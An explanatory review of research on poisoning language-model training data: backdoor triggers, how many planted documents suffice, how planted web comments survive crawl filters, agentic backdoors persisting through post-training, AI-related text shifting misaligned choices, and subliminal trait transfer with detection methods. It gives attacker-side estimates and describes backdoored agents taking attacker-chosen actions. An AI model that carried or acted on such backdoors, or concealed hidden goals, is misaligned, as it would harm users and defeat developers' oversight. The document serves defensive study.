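A larger crawl can make a model easier to poison. It includes more pages where strangers can plant text, and the extra clean text protects the model less than researchers once assumed.

Most research on poisoning, the planting of text to change what a model learns, concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The model behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary tests rarely reveal the backdoor.

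Whether a larger dataset is easier to poison depends on whether the attacker needs to plant a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. If the attacker needs a fixed share, the work grows with the dataset. For example, 0.1% of the 5.5 trillion tokens used to train the larger Olmo 3 model would be 5.5 billion tokens, or about 4 billion words. If a fixed number of documents is enough, adding clean text doesn't protect the model, and a larger crawl is more likely to pick up enough planted pages.

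### A share of the data or a number of documents

Early experiments on pretraining could not show which of the two views was right. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data for each attack. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats part of the experiment, reports that the simplest attack still worked at 0.001%. Because the amount of text never changed, a smaller share always meant fewer poisoned documents.

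Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text separately. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

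The behaviour the researchers planted was harmless. The model was to write gibberish whenever it met the trigger. They measured this with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

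Larger models may make up for the dilution by learning more from each example. This can't fully explain the result, because the 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents whether it was trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. A more likely reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently. By contrast, Wei and colleagues found that models' ordinary memorisation of a repeated passage weakened when more text surrounded it.

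Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second harmless behaviour, which they planted by resuming the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data.

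The number 250 is therefore specific to one simple behaviour. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. By the standard approximation, the largest model in that study took about 2 × 10²² FLOPs to train, a fiftieth of the compute used to train the larger Olmo 3 model.

Some evidence from fine-tuning suggests that larger models are no safer from poisoning. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-parameter model as in a 770-million-parameter one. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) compares large and small models from eight families, and Souly and colleagues summarise it as finding that larger models are more susceptible.

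### How planted text reaches the training set

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents straight into the training data. Text planted on the web first has to get through a crawl and a series of filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would happen to comments that an attacker leaves on other people's pages. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

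P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They found comment systems on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive. To avoid harming real websites, they swapped planted comments for existing ones in stored copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the tools used for Olmo 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the English filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier. Overall, 5.5% got through the filters, which gives

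0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker choosing pages at random from the crawl would need to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 planted comments into the training set. Only about 6,000 of those pages would have comments, so the attacker would post far fewer than 190,000 comments.

The same arithmetic shows the effect of a stricter filter. The last row of the table is hypothetical, and the others use the pass rates that Graf and colleagues measured.

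| Filtering after text extraction | Share of pages that pass | Pages to try for 250 surviving comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10,000 |
| Rules only | 28.8% | 36,000 |
| Rules and English filters | 11.6% | 88,000 |
| Rules, English filters and quality classifier | 5.5% | 190,000 |
| Filters ten times as strict overall | 0.55% | 1.9 million |

Filtering makes the attack about 18 times as much work, and a developer who trained on the unfiltered pool would lose that protection. But the filters are applied to whole documents, so they remove planted comments only by removing the pages that contain them. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds to get more of them through, the survival rate did not improve significantly.

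If a strict filter leads a developer to repeat the remaining text, the model also sees each surviving comment several times. In the 2023 fine-tuning study, longer training made poisoning more effective, with the largest changes after three to six epochs. Using more crawls could have a similar effect if the developer keeps copies from different archives, as in FineWeb. None of these studies measured whether repeated copies affect a model as much as separate documents do in pretraining.

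The figure of 190,000 pages is a rough guide at best. The experiment had no moderators or spam filters, which would remove some comments before a crawler arrived. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment systems let people post without an account, so an attacker limited to those would need to try about 800,000 randomly chosen pages.

A larger problem is that the estimate combines documents of very different lengths. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match their 420,000 tokens, which means trying some 6 million pages. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned documents were less effective when many fell in the same training step. That suggests the number of training steps containing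 poisoned text matters as well as the amount of text, but they did not compare short documents with long ones.

How easily a model can be poisoned also depends on the kind of text planted. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of planted text, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents, while false or biased claims in ordinary prose survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore works well against the gibberish attack in the 250-document experiment, but much less well against propaganda.

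Some of the text that strangers can put on a page never reaches a training set. Advertisers also place text on sites they don't own, but Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on crawled pages. This is because the adverts load only after Common Crawl has saved the page. Even a crawler that waited for them to load captured no text written by advertisers. A developer's choice of crawling method can thus block one way of poisoning a model without any filtering.

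### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Some website owners already serve misleading text to AI crawlers on purpose. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied three tools used for this. Two of them trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and the third serves text and code with deliberate errors. The study found 564 documents from these tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb. The FineWeb page shows that such material can pass through a real filtering process, though one page is far fewer than 250.

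Zhang and colleagues also tested whether filters would catch the faulty code. About two thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, but 93.6% passed a public set of filters for code, compared with 95.0% of real code. For the maze pages, a trivial formatting change raised the pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%. These filters check whether a document looks right without checking whether it is correct.

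An attacker can also take over a source that a dataset already uses. Image datasets made up of links are vulnerable because some of the linked domains expire. Zhang and colleagues cite work led by Nicholas Carlini, which found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets by buying about $60 worth of expired domains. Links let owners withdraw their images, but they also let a domain's new owner replace them. A stored hash of the original file would reveal the change.

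The same researchers estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, as Souly and colleagues report. That attack depends on a source that developers are known to use and trust. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's dataset, so comments across the web could in principle affect about twice as many documents as all of Wikipedia contains.

### Does post-training remove the poison?

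Developers usually choose their post-training data carefully. If post-training removed whatever an attacker had planted, poisoned pretraining data would matter much less. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it does, and two later studies reached different results.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, mostly from FineWeb, with 0.1% poison. They then used three stages of clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent take an action the attacker had chosen. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each test request and counted the attack as successful if the agent took that action at least once.

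| Model size | Success with the more effective trigger | Success with the less effective trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

When single runs are counted instead, the success rate for the largest model was 50.9% with the more effective trigger and 1.8% with the other. Without a trigger, poisoned models took the action in at most 0.06% of runs. Their scores on ordinary tests were close to those of clean models, so a developer checking general ability would not have noticed the poisoning.

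All three models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents in the same amount of text. The experiment therefore shows that larger models kept the backdoor better, but it doesn't show whether it is the number of poisoned documents that matters or their share of the text.

Hu and colleagues also tried less poison on the largest model, using the less effective trigger. At their lowest rate, 0.0005%, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 tries per request. That rate comes to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but spread over 2,500 documents instead of 250. The result comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse, at 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. For this more harmful behaviour, half a million tokens were enough to create a weak backdoor but not a reliable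 one.

Graf and colleagues tested a different kind of poison, text that praises one company or product over a rival. This poison has no trigger, so they measured whether the model preferred the promoted name in general. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The table compares pairs of models trained on similar amounts of poison that made up very different shares of their training data. The token counts are calculated from the training set-up. The last two columns show how much more often, in percentage points, a poisoned model preferred the promoted name than a clean model of the same size did.

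| Model size | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

After pretraining, the two models in the first pair shifted by nearly the same amount despite a tenfold difference in the poisoned share, which supports the view that the number of poisoned documents matters. The second pair fits less well, since the larger model shifted noticeably less. Model size changes along with the share in both pairs, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than Souly and colleagues' runs at a fixed size.

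Fine-tuning then removed more of the effect from the larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend.

The difference may come from what each group planted. A preference between two companies can affect any conversation, so training on ordinary, balanced conversations may weaken it. A backdoor stays inactive unless its trigger appears, which doesn't happen in clean post-training data. If this is right, larger models are better both at learning from post-training and at keeping behaviour that post-training doesn't affect. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies differ in other ways. Hu and colleagues used larger models and counted even a single success in 32 runs, which picks up rare behaviour that an average preference score would hide.

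Developers therefore can't rely on post-training to remove backdoors. Hu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's actions before it carries them out, because a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document to prevent the attack.

### General damage to the model

Poison can also make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They compared each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

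Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

Here ε is the share of training tokens that are poisoned, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Cutting ε to a tenth of its value reduces the damage to a tenth if *a* is 1, and to about a thirtieth if *a* is 1.5.

Adding clean text does help here, because it reduces the share of poison. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than the backdoor studies and warn that the formula may not hold for very small ones. Still, 420,000 tokens would be less than a ten-millionth of Olmo 3's training data, and so little text seems unlikely to noticeably lower a large model's general quality. Large models also tolerated plenty of random junk in other experiments.

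Their simplified statistical model may explain why damage and backdoors behave differently. In it, each training example carries information about one of many features. If a feature has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can make the estimate badly wrong. Doubling the share of poison then affects twice as many features and roughly doubles the error. If every feature has plenty of clean examples, the poison has only a small effect on each estimate. The error is the square of that effect, so halving the share of poison cuts the error to about a quarter.

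A backdoor trigger is like a feature that appears in no clean examples, though Halder and colleagues don't apply their model to backdoors. By the same reasoning, a false claim about an obscure person should be easier to plant than a false claim about the capital of France, because millions of pages contradict the second. Adding clean text would then protect the model only if that text covered the subject under attack.

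### Which text should a developer leave out?

Suppose 300 planted documents get through every filter, and 250 are enough for a backdoor. If the developer halves the dataset by removing books, research papers and other text that strangers can't alter, all 300 remain and the attack still works. If the developer instead removes two thirds of all documents at random, about 100 remain, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiment, though the attacker could offset this by planting three times as many documents. If the developer removes every source the attacker could write to, no planted documents remain.

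If the success of a backdoor depends only on the number of poisoned documents, removing trusted text gives no protection against it. Removing trusted text also raises the poisoned share of the remaining data, which makes general damage to the model worse. Excluding sources that strangers can write to reduces both the number and the share of poisoned documents.

The evidence supports the first half of this argument fairly well. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size, and the backdoors appeared after similar numbers of poisoned documents. The second half rests mostly on arithmetic. None of these studies removed the open sources from a real crawl and measured whether an attack became harder.

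Anthropic makes the related point that attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get text into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would use one page could make that page longer. On this view, control over sources matters more than the exact number of documents an attack needs.

Excluding text from sources that anyone can write to is hard, because almost anyone can publish a website. Removing comments would not have stopped the tools that Zhang and colleagues studied, since the site owners served the misleading text themselves, and it would not stop someone who buys an expired domain. A developer who wanted to exclude all such text would need a list of approved sites and a way to notice when one changes hands. Checking licences would not be enough, since the openly licensed Common Pile includes discussions from sites where anyone can post.

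Removing every site where anyone can post would also remove useful text, such as the gardener's forum post on tomato blight. A developer who did this might see the same weakness in everyday reasoning that the Common Pile's makers saw.

Graf and colleagues propose narrower measures. A developer could remove comments during text extraction and keep the article above them, or apply a separate filter to the comments. It could also give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, or compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as a higher risk. Removing comments would lose little from a news site but almost everything from a forum, where the posts are the content. For forums, a developer might accept only posts that have stayed up for some time, which would give moderators a chance to remove planted ones. The delay would also give people time to object to the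 use of their data, as the EDPB recommends, but neither benefit has been measured.

Developers of models in less common languages have more reason to take such steps. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can more easily saturate the available text in a language with fewer pages. These developers also have the least text to spare.

Comment sections and forums are also where private individuals are most likely to name themselves and their neighbours. A developer who leaves these pages out collects less personal data and gives attackers fewer places to plant text.

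Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the planted text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. To use this advantage after release, the developer must still have the training data, or at least a record of where each document came from.

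## Can unexamined text change a model's values?

Text can affect how a model behaves even if nobody planted it for that purpose. A large web crawl includes novels, news stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. A model trained to predict this text might learn that AI systems behave this way, and do the same once a developer turns it into an assistant.

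Researchers can't inspect a model's values directly, so they look at the choices it tends to make when goals conflict. Experiments suggest that text about AI can shift those choices, and that adding good examples has a larger effect than removing bad ones. In other experiments, models have picked up preferences from text that shows no sign of them, but in each case another model had written or selected the text.

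### Stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models that differed mainly in the material about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a stage often called midtraining, which uses longer and better documents.

For one model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI. A single term such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI" was enough to remove a document, while other terms counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The list flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating some of the remaining documents. They designed the list to miss as little as possible, so it also caught harmless text, including a podcast excerpt that was mostly an advert for a networking course.

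Other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and described AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

The researchers tested the models on two-choice questions that a language model had written from texts on AI safety. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so the researchers could check whether any effect carried over to new situations.

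The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. After post-training, the researchers told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training: matched questions | Before post-training: held-out questions | After post-training: matched questions | After post-training: held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
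| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Unfiltered, negative documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Unfiltered, negative documents at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered, positive documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Unfiltered, positive documents at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Text about AI removed, positive documents throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

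Before post-training, removing text about AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, while adding positive documents cut them to 9%. Adding negative documents throughout training raised the rate only to 51% and made no difference on the held-out questions. The positive documents helped as much on the held-out questions as on the matched ones, so the model had learned more than the right answers for particular situations.

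Timing made a large difference. Documents added only in a final billion tokens of training had stronger effects than documents spread throughout, even though there were less than a tenth as many.

All the models then went through the same post-training, which narrowed the differences without removing them. Oddly, the model trained with negative documents throughout ended at 21%, better than both the unfiltered model and the filtered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. But this model's rate had already dropped early in midtraining, while it was still training on negative documents, and they could not explain why. They trained only one model for each condition, so the result may not replicate. Adding negative documents at the end, however, left the model worse after post-training, at 43%.

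The post-training was also a weak test of what developers can do at that stage. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and barely covered deception or power-seeking. OLMo 2 7B, an existing model of similar size that was not trained on the added documents, made misaligned choices only 8% of the time when given the same instruction.

### What two-option questions can measure

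The researchers asked every question with the two answers in both orders, so a model that picked at random or always picked the first answer would make misaligned choices 50% of the time. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour one position, so part of the gap between its 45% and the filtered model's 31% may come from trouble with the question format. This can't explain rates of 74% or 1%, so the evidence that documents about AI can change a model's answers is stronger than the evidence that ordinary web text makes them worse.

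The right answers are also obvious to a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A model can recognise the expected answer and still act differently when running commands on a computer, but Tice and colleagues' models were too small to test as agents.

The benefit of the positive documents was fairly narrow. They hardly changed scores on a test of broad personality traits. The researchers separately tested public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. These were much less effective than documents about the kinds of situation in the test, perhaps because most of a novel is about something else.

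Good examples in pretraining also failed to protect the models against bad examples later. The researchers fine-tuned their models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment, and it did so here regardless of the pretraining data. After training on the financial advice, the model given positive documents in pretraining recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. More ordinary fine-tuning, on computer code and multiple-choice questions, left the rates of misaligned choices roughly unchanged.

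### When toxic text helps

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, out of pretraining data made models produce less of it but also made them worse at identifying it. Filtering for quality also made models worse at identifying toxic text, but it made them produce more. A developer therefore can't assume that a general quality filter will make a model better behaved.

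In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic text might make a model easier to correct in post-training. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a filtered web dataset, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25%.

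The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. The scores range from 0 to 100 and come from automatic toxicity ratings of the models' responses to a set of prompts.

| Method applied after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
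| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic, but every correction method left it less toxic than the model trained without it. Steering made the largest difference. It finds a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes toxic text from other text, then pushes the activity the opposite way while the model writes.

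Li and colleagues think this works better when the model has learned a clear concept of toxicity. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If toxic text is rare, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with those for other subjects, and pushing against it disturbs them too. In a tiny artificial model, adding more examples of a rare concept sharply reduced its overlap, measured as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's. In the larger models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from internal activity slightly more accurately after training on 4chan text, which gives the explanation some support.

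For most methods, the benefit peaked at around 10% to 15% 4chan text and then shrank. Strong steering also damaged the model, raising its loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65. A developer who does no post-training, or releases the pretrained model for others to use, gets the extra toxicity without the remedy.

This experiment and Tice and colleagues' work both suggest that a model benefits from learning what bad behaviour looks like, provided that something else in its training marks the behaviour as bad. Many of the positive documents described an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it. These results count against removing a whole subject because some of the text is unpleasant, but they give little support for keeping an unfiltered crawl, because the researchers in both studies chose what to add and measured the result.

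### Traits that leave no visible sign

In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). In a more worrying version, a teacher fine-tuned to misbehave passed on its misbehaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with sinister associations, such as 666.

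The student and teacher usually have to start from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. According to *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), the theorem shows that one sufficiently small training step on any output from the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change *d*. For a given input, let the matrix *J* describe how the model's output responds to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. Training the student to match it, with squared error as the loss, changes the student's parameters by

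η *J*ᵀ*Jd*

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change, *d*, is η‖*Jd*‖². A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whether the input is a list of numbers or a news story. If the student had started from different parameters, its output would respond to them differently, and nothing would tie its training step to *d*.

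This is only part of the explanation. Real training takes many steps, and in most of the experiments the researchers gave the teacher the trait through a prompt, which doesn't change its parameters.

### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

Lists of numbers are rare in pretraining data, but paraphrases are not, since some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether accurate paraphrases can pass a trait from one model to another. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a certain animal, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the original meaning. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on paraphrases from a model with no favourite animal.

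The preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points and the preference for eagles by 11. The preferences for elephants and wolves rose by 2 or 3 points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that insulted their favourite animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The student's preference rose by 18 points for dolphins and 13 for eagles, nearly the same as before. In a second check, the researchers found that fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases softened or reversed the insult. Someone who read this dataset would expect it to make a model dislike dolphins.

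### Does this happen in pretraining?

None of these experiments involved pretraining, and there are good reasons to doubt that the effect would carry over to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on how the student is trained. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional parameters and disappeared when the researchers trained all the original parameters.

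Subliminal learning also depended on the wording around the text. In one test, a Qwen model named the wolf 9% of the time before fine-tuning. Afterwards it did so 50% of the time when given the same opening instruction as in training, but only 13% without it. Removing the markers that separate conversation turns eliminated the effect. Pretraining normally updates every parameter and uses plain documents without such markers, so on this evidence it is a poor setting for subliminal learning.

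Models also vary in how much they are affected. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that, of three models, Qwen changed most and Ministral hardly changed. Data from teachers that favoured a particular politician also made Qwen less reluctant to discuss politicians at all, so the effects can extend beyond the trait itself.

The negative results call for caution, because a dataset that has no effect under one training method may have one under another. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) could identify a teacher's trait from the numbers it generated even when training on those numbers had not changed the student. Two changes to the training method, one of which was adding a few random tokens to the student's instructions, then produced the effect in Llama models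 that had shown little sign of it. Cloud and colleagues also found their strongest effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published how that service works.

A model pretrained from scratch begins with random parameters, so it doesn't share a trained starting point with any model that wrote its training data, even if the same company made both. The risk of text changing a model's values is greater when a developer continues to train an existing model on text from a related model, which is common in post-training and possible in midtraining.

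Traits can sometimes pass between models that don't share a starting point. Hu and colleagues describe work in which this happened when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. They also tested a method, developed by Aden-Ali and colleagues, that uses only existing text. A small model scored 740,000 examples, each with a better and a worse answer to a question, by how well they fitted a prompt that told it to be sycophantic or evil. The researchers then trained models from other families on 25,000 high-scoring examples. These examples appear unrelated to the prompt, but the models became more sycophantic or more misaligned.

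This matters for data filtering because developers often use one model to select text for another. In principle, the selected text could carry some of the selecting model's biases. But in this experiment the researchers deliberately selected for a bad trait and trained the models on preferences between answers. Nobody has shown that an ordinary quality filter has the same effect in pretraining.

There is no comparable evidence for ordinary human writing. The theorem doesn't apply to it, because human writers share no parameters with a language model. A model may learn an opinion that many people express, but that opinion is visible in the text. Hu and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to find evidence of hidden effects outside datasets built to produce them. However, a recent crawl contains pages that models wrote, usually without a label, so a developer can't treat the whole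 web as human text.

### Tracing a trait to its source

If reading the text doesn't reveal the trait, a developer might instead look for the examples that caused it. Data attribution does this by comparing gradients. A gradient describes how the loss on some text changes as each parameter changes, and so how training on that text would alter the model. If training on a list of numbers would change the parameters in much the same way as training on the answer "dog", the numbers probably encourage that answer. One standard estimate of the influence of a training example *z* on an answer *q* is

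∇L(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*q*)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and *H* describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. *H* is far too large to compute for a language model, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

Weckbecker and colleagues tested three such methods on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the teacher's data by estimated influence, then trained new students on different parts of the ranking. If the estimates are accurate, the top tenth should pass on the trait and the bottom tenth should not.

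The best method, EK-FAC, approximates *H*. It worked well for one Qwen model's preference for dogs. The top 30% of examples had the same effect as the whole dataset, and removing enough of the most influential examples took the preference below its original level. It worked much less well for the same model's preference for elephants. For OLMo 3 7B, ranking whole examples was almost useless except for the dog preference. The two simpler methods, which leave out *H*, had no statistically significant effect in more than a third of the cases.

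Ranking single tokens was more reliable than ranking whole examples, probably because the trait depends on a small number of tokens scattered through the data. Teachers with different favourite animals would have written about a tenth of the tokens differently. Training only on these tokens usually isolated the trait better than any of the attribution methods did. However, to find them, the researchers needed several other teachers that differed only in their favourite animal, which a developer investigating a suspicious dataset wouldn't have.

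Attribution has a similar weakness, since someone must first specify the behaviour to trace. It also takes a lot of computation. The possibility of tracing bad behaviour later is a reason to keep a training set, but only a modest one given the results so far.

### Finding a trait nobody suspected

Two recent methods try to reveal a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. SALVE, by Hu and colleagues, looks for an instruction that would make the original model likely to write the data. It first finds a string of artificial tokens that has this effect, then asks the model to describe the tokens in words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On numbers from teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 attempts produced an instruction that named the right animal. Seven methods that did not ask the model to describe the artificial tokens never named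 the right animal.

SALVE also found signs of sycophancy and misalignment in the selected preference data, but almost never in a random sample. Its descriptions can include invented details. For example, one model's account of a sycophantic instruction drifted into an unrelated complaint about carbohydrates. A single instruction may also capture only the most obvious trait in a large, varied dataset.

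Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, compares what a model learns from several datasets that came from the same teacher. They fine-tuned one model separately on each dataset and recorded how its parameters changed. The skills it learned varied from task to task, but the teacher's trait should have changed the parameters in much the same way every time. The method estimates the direction of the trait as

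*S*⁻¹*m*

where *m* is the average change in the parameters and *S* measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Suppose three datasets change the parameters by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 3, 9 and 3 in the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 5, so the skill dominates. The variances are about 0.007 and 8, and dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill.

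The researchers used ten kinds of data, including computer code, news summaries and lists of colours. For each kind, they estimated the trait from the other nine, then subtracted it from what the model had learned. In every case they report, some amount of subtraction removed the preference for the animal without harming task performance. Pushing the parameters much further along the same line made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. This would let a developer discover the trait without guessing it first.

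Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences, in one 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA. The method always returns some direction, so a person still has to work out whether that direction represents a trait. The method also needs several varied datasets from one teacher. A company that generates its own synthetic data could supply them, but a web crawl has millions of authors rather than a single teacher.

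### Leaving text out or adding to it

For visible influence, Tice and colleagues found that adding good documents did more than filtering, and that doing both helped only slightly more. After post-training, the model trained on added positive documents made misaligned choices on 9% of the matched questions, or 7% if the researchers had also removed other text about AI. Adding documents also means developers don't have to find every bad one. The additions cost only about $500 for a billion tokens, and they were generated, so the developer didn't have to collect more web text.

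The changes reduced capability somewhat. Average scores on seven ordinary tests fell from 49% to 45% with positive documents throughout, to 47% with positive documents at the end, and to 48% with filtering alone. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs, so they don't know how much of the drop is due to chance.

Filtering may still be the better choice for specific material. Tice and colleagues mention detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching it. Adding examples of good behaviour wouldn't remove that knowledge. Such a narrow filter would be similar to removing dangerous science, and would discard much less than 9% of the data.

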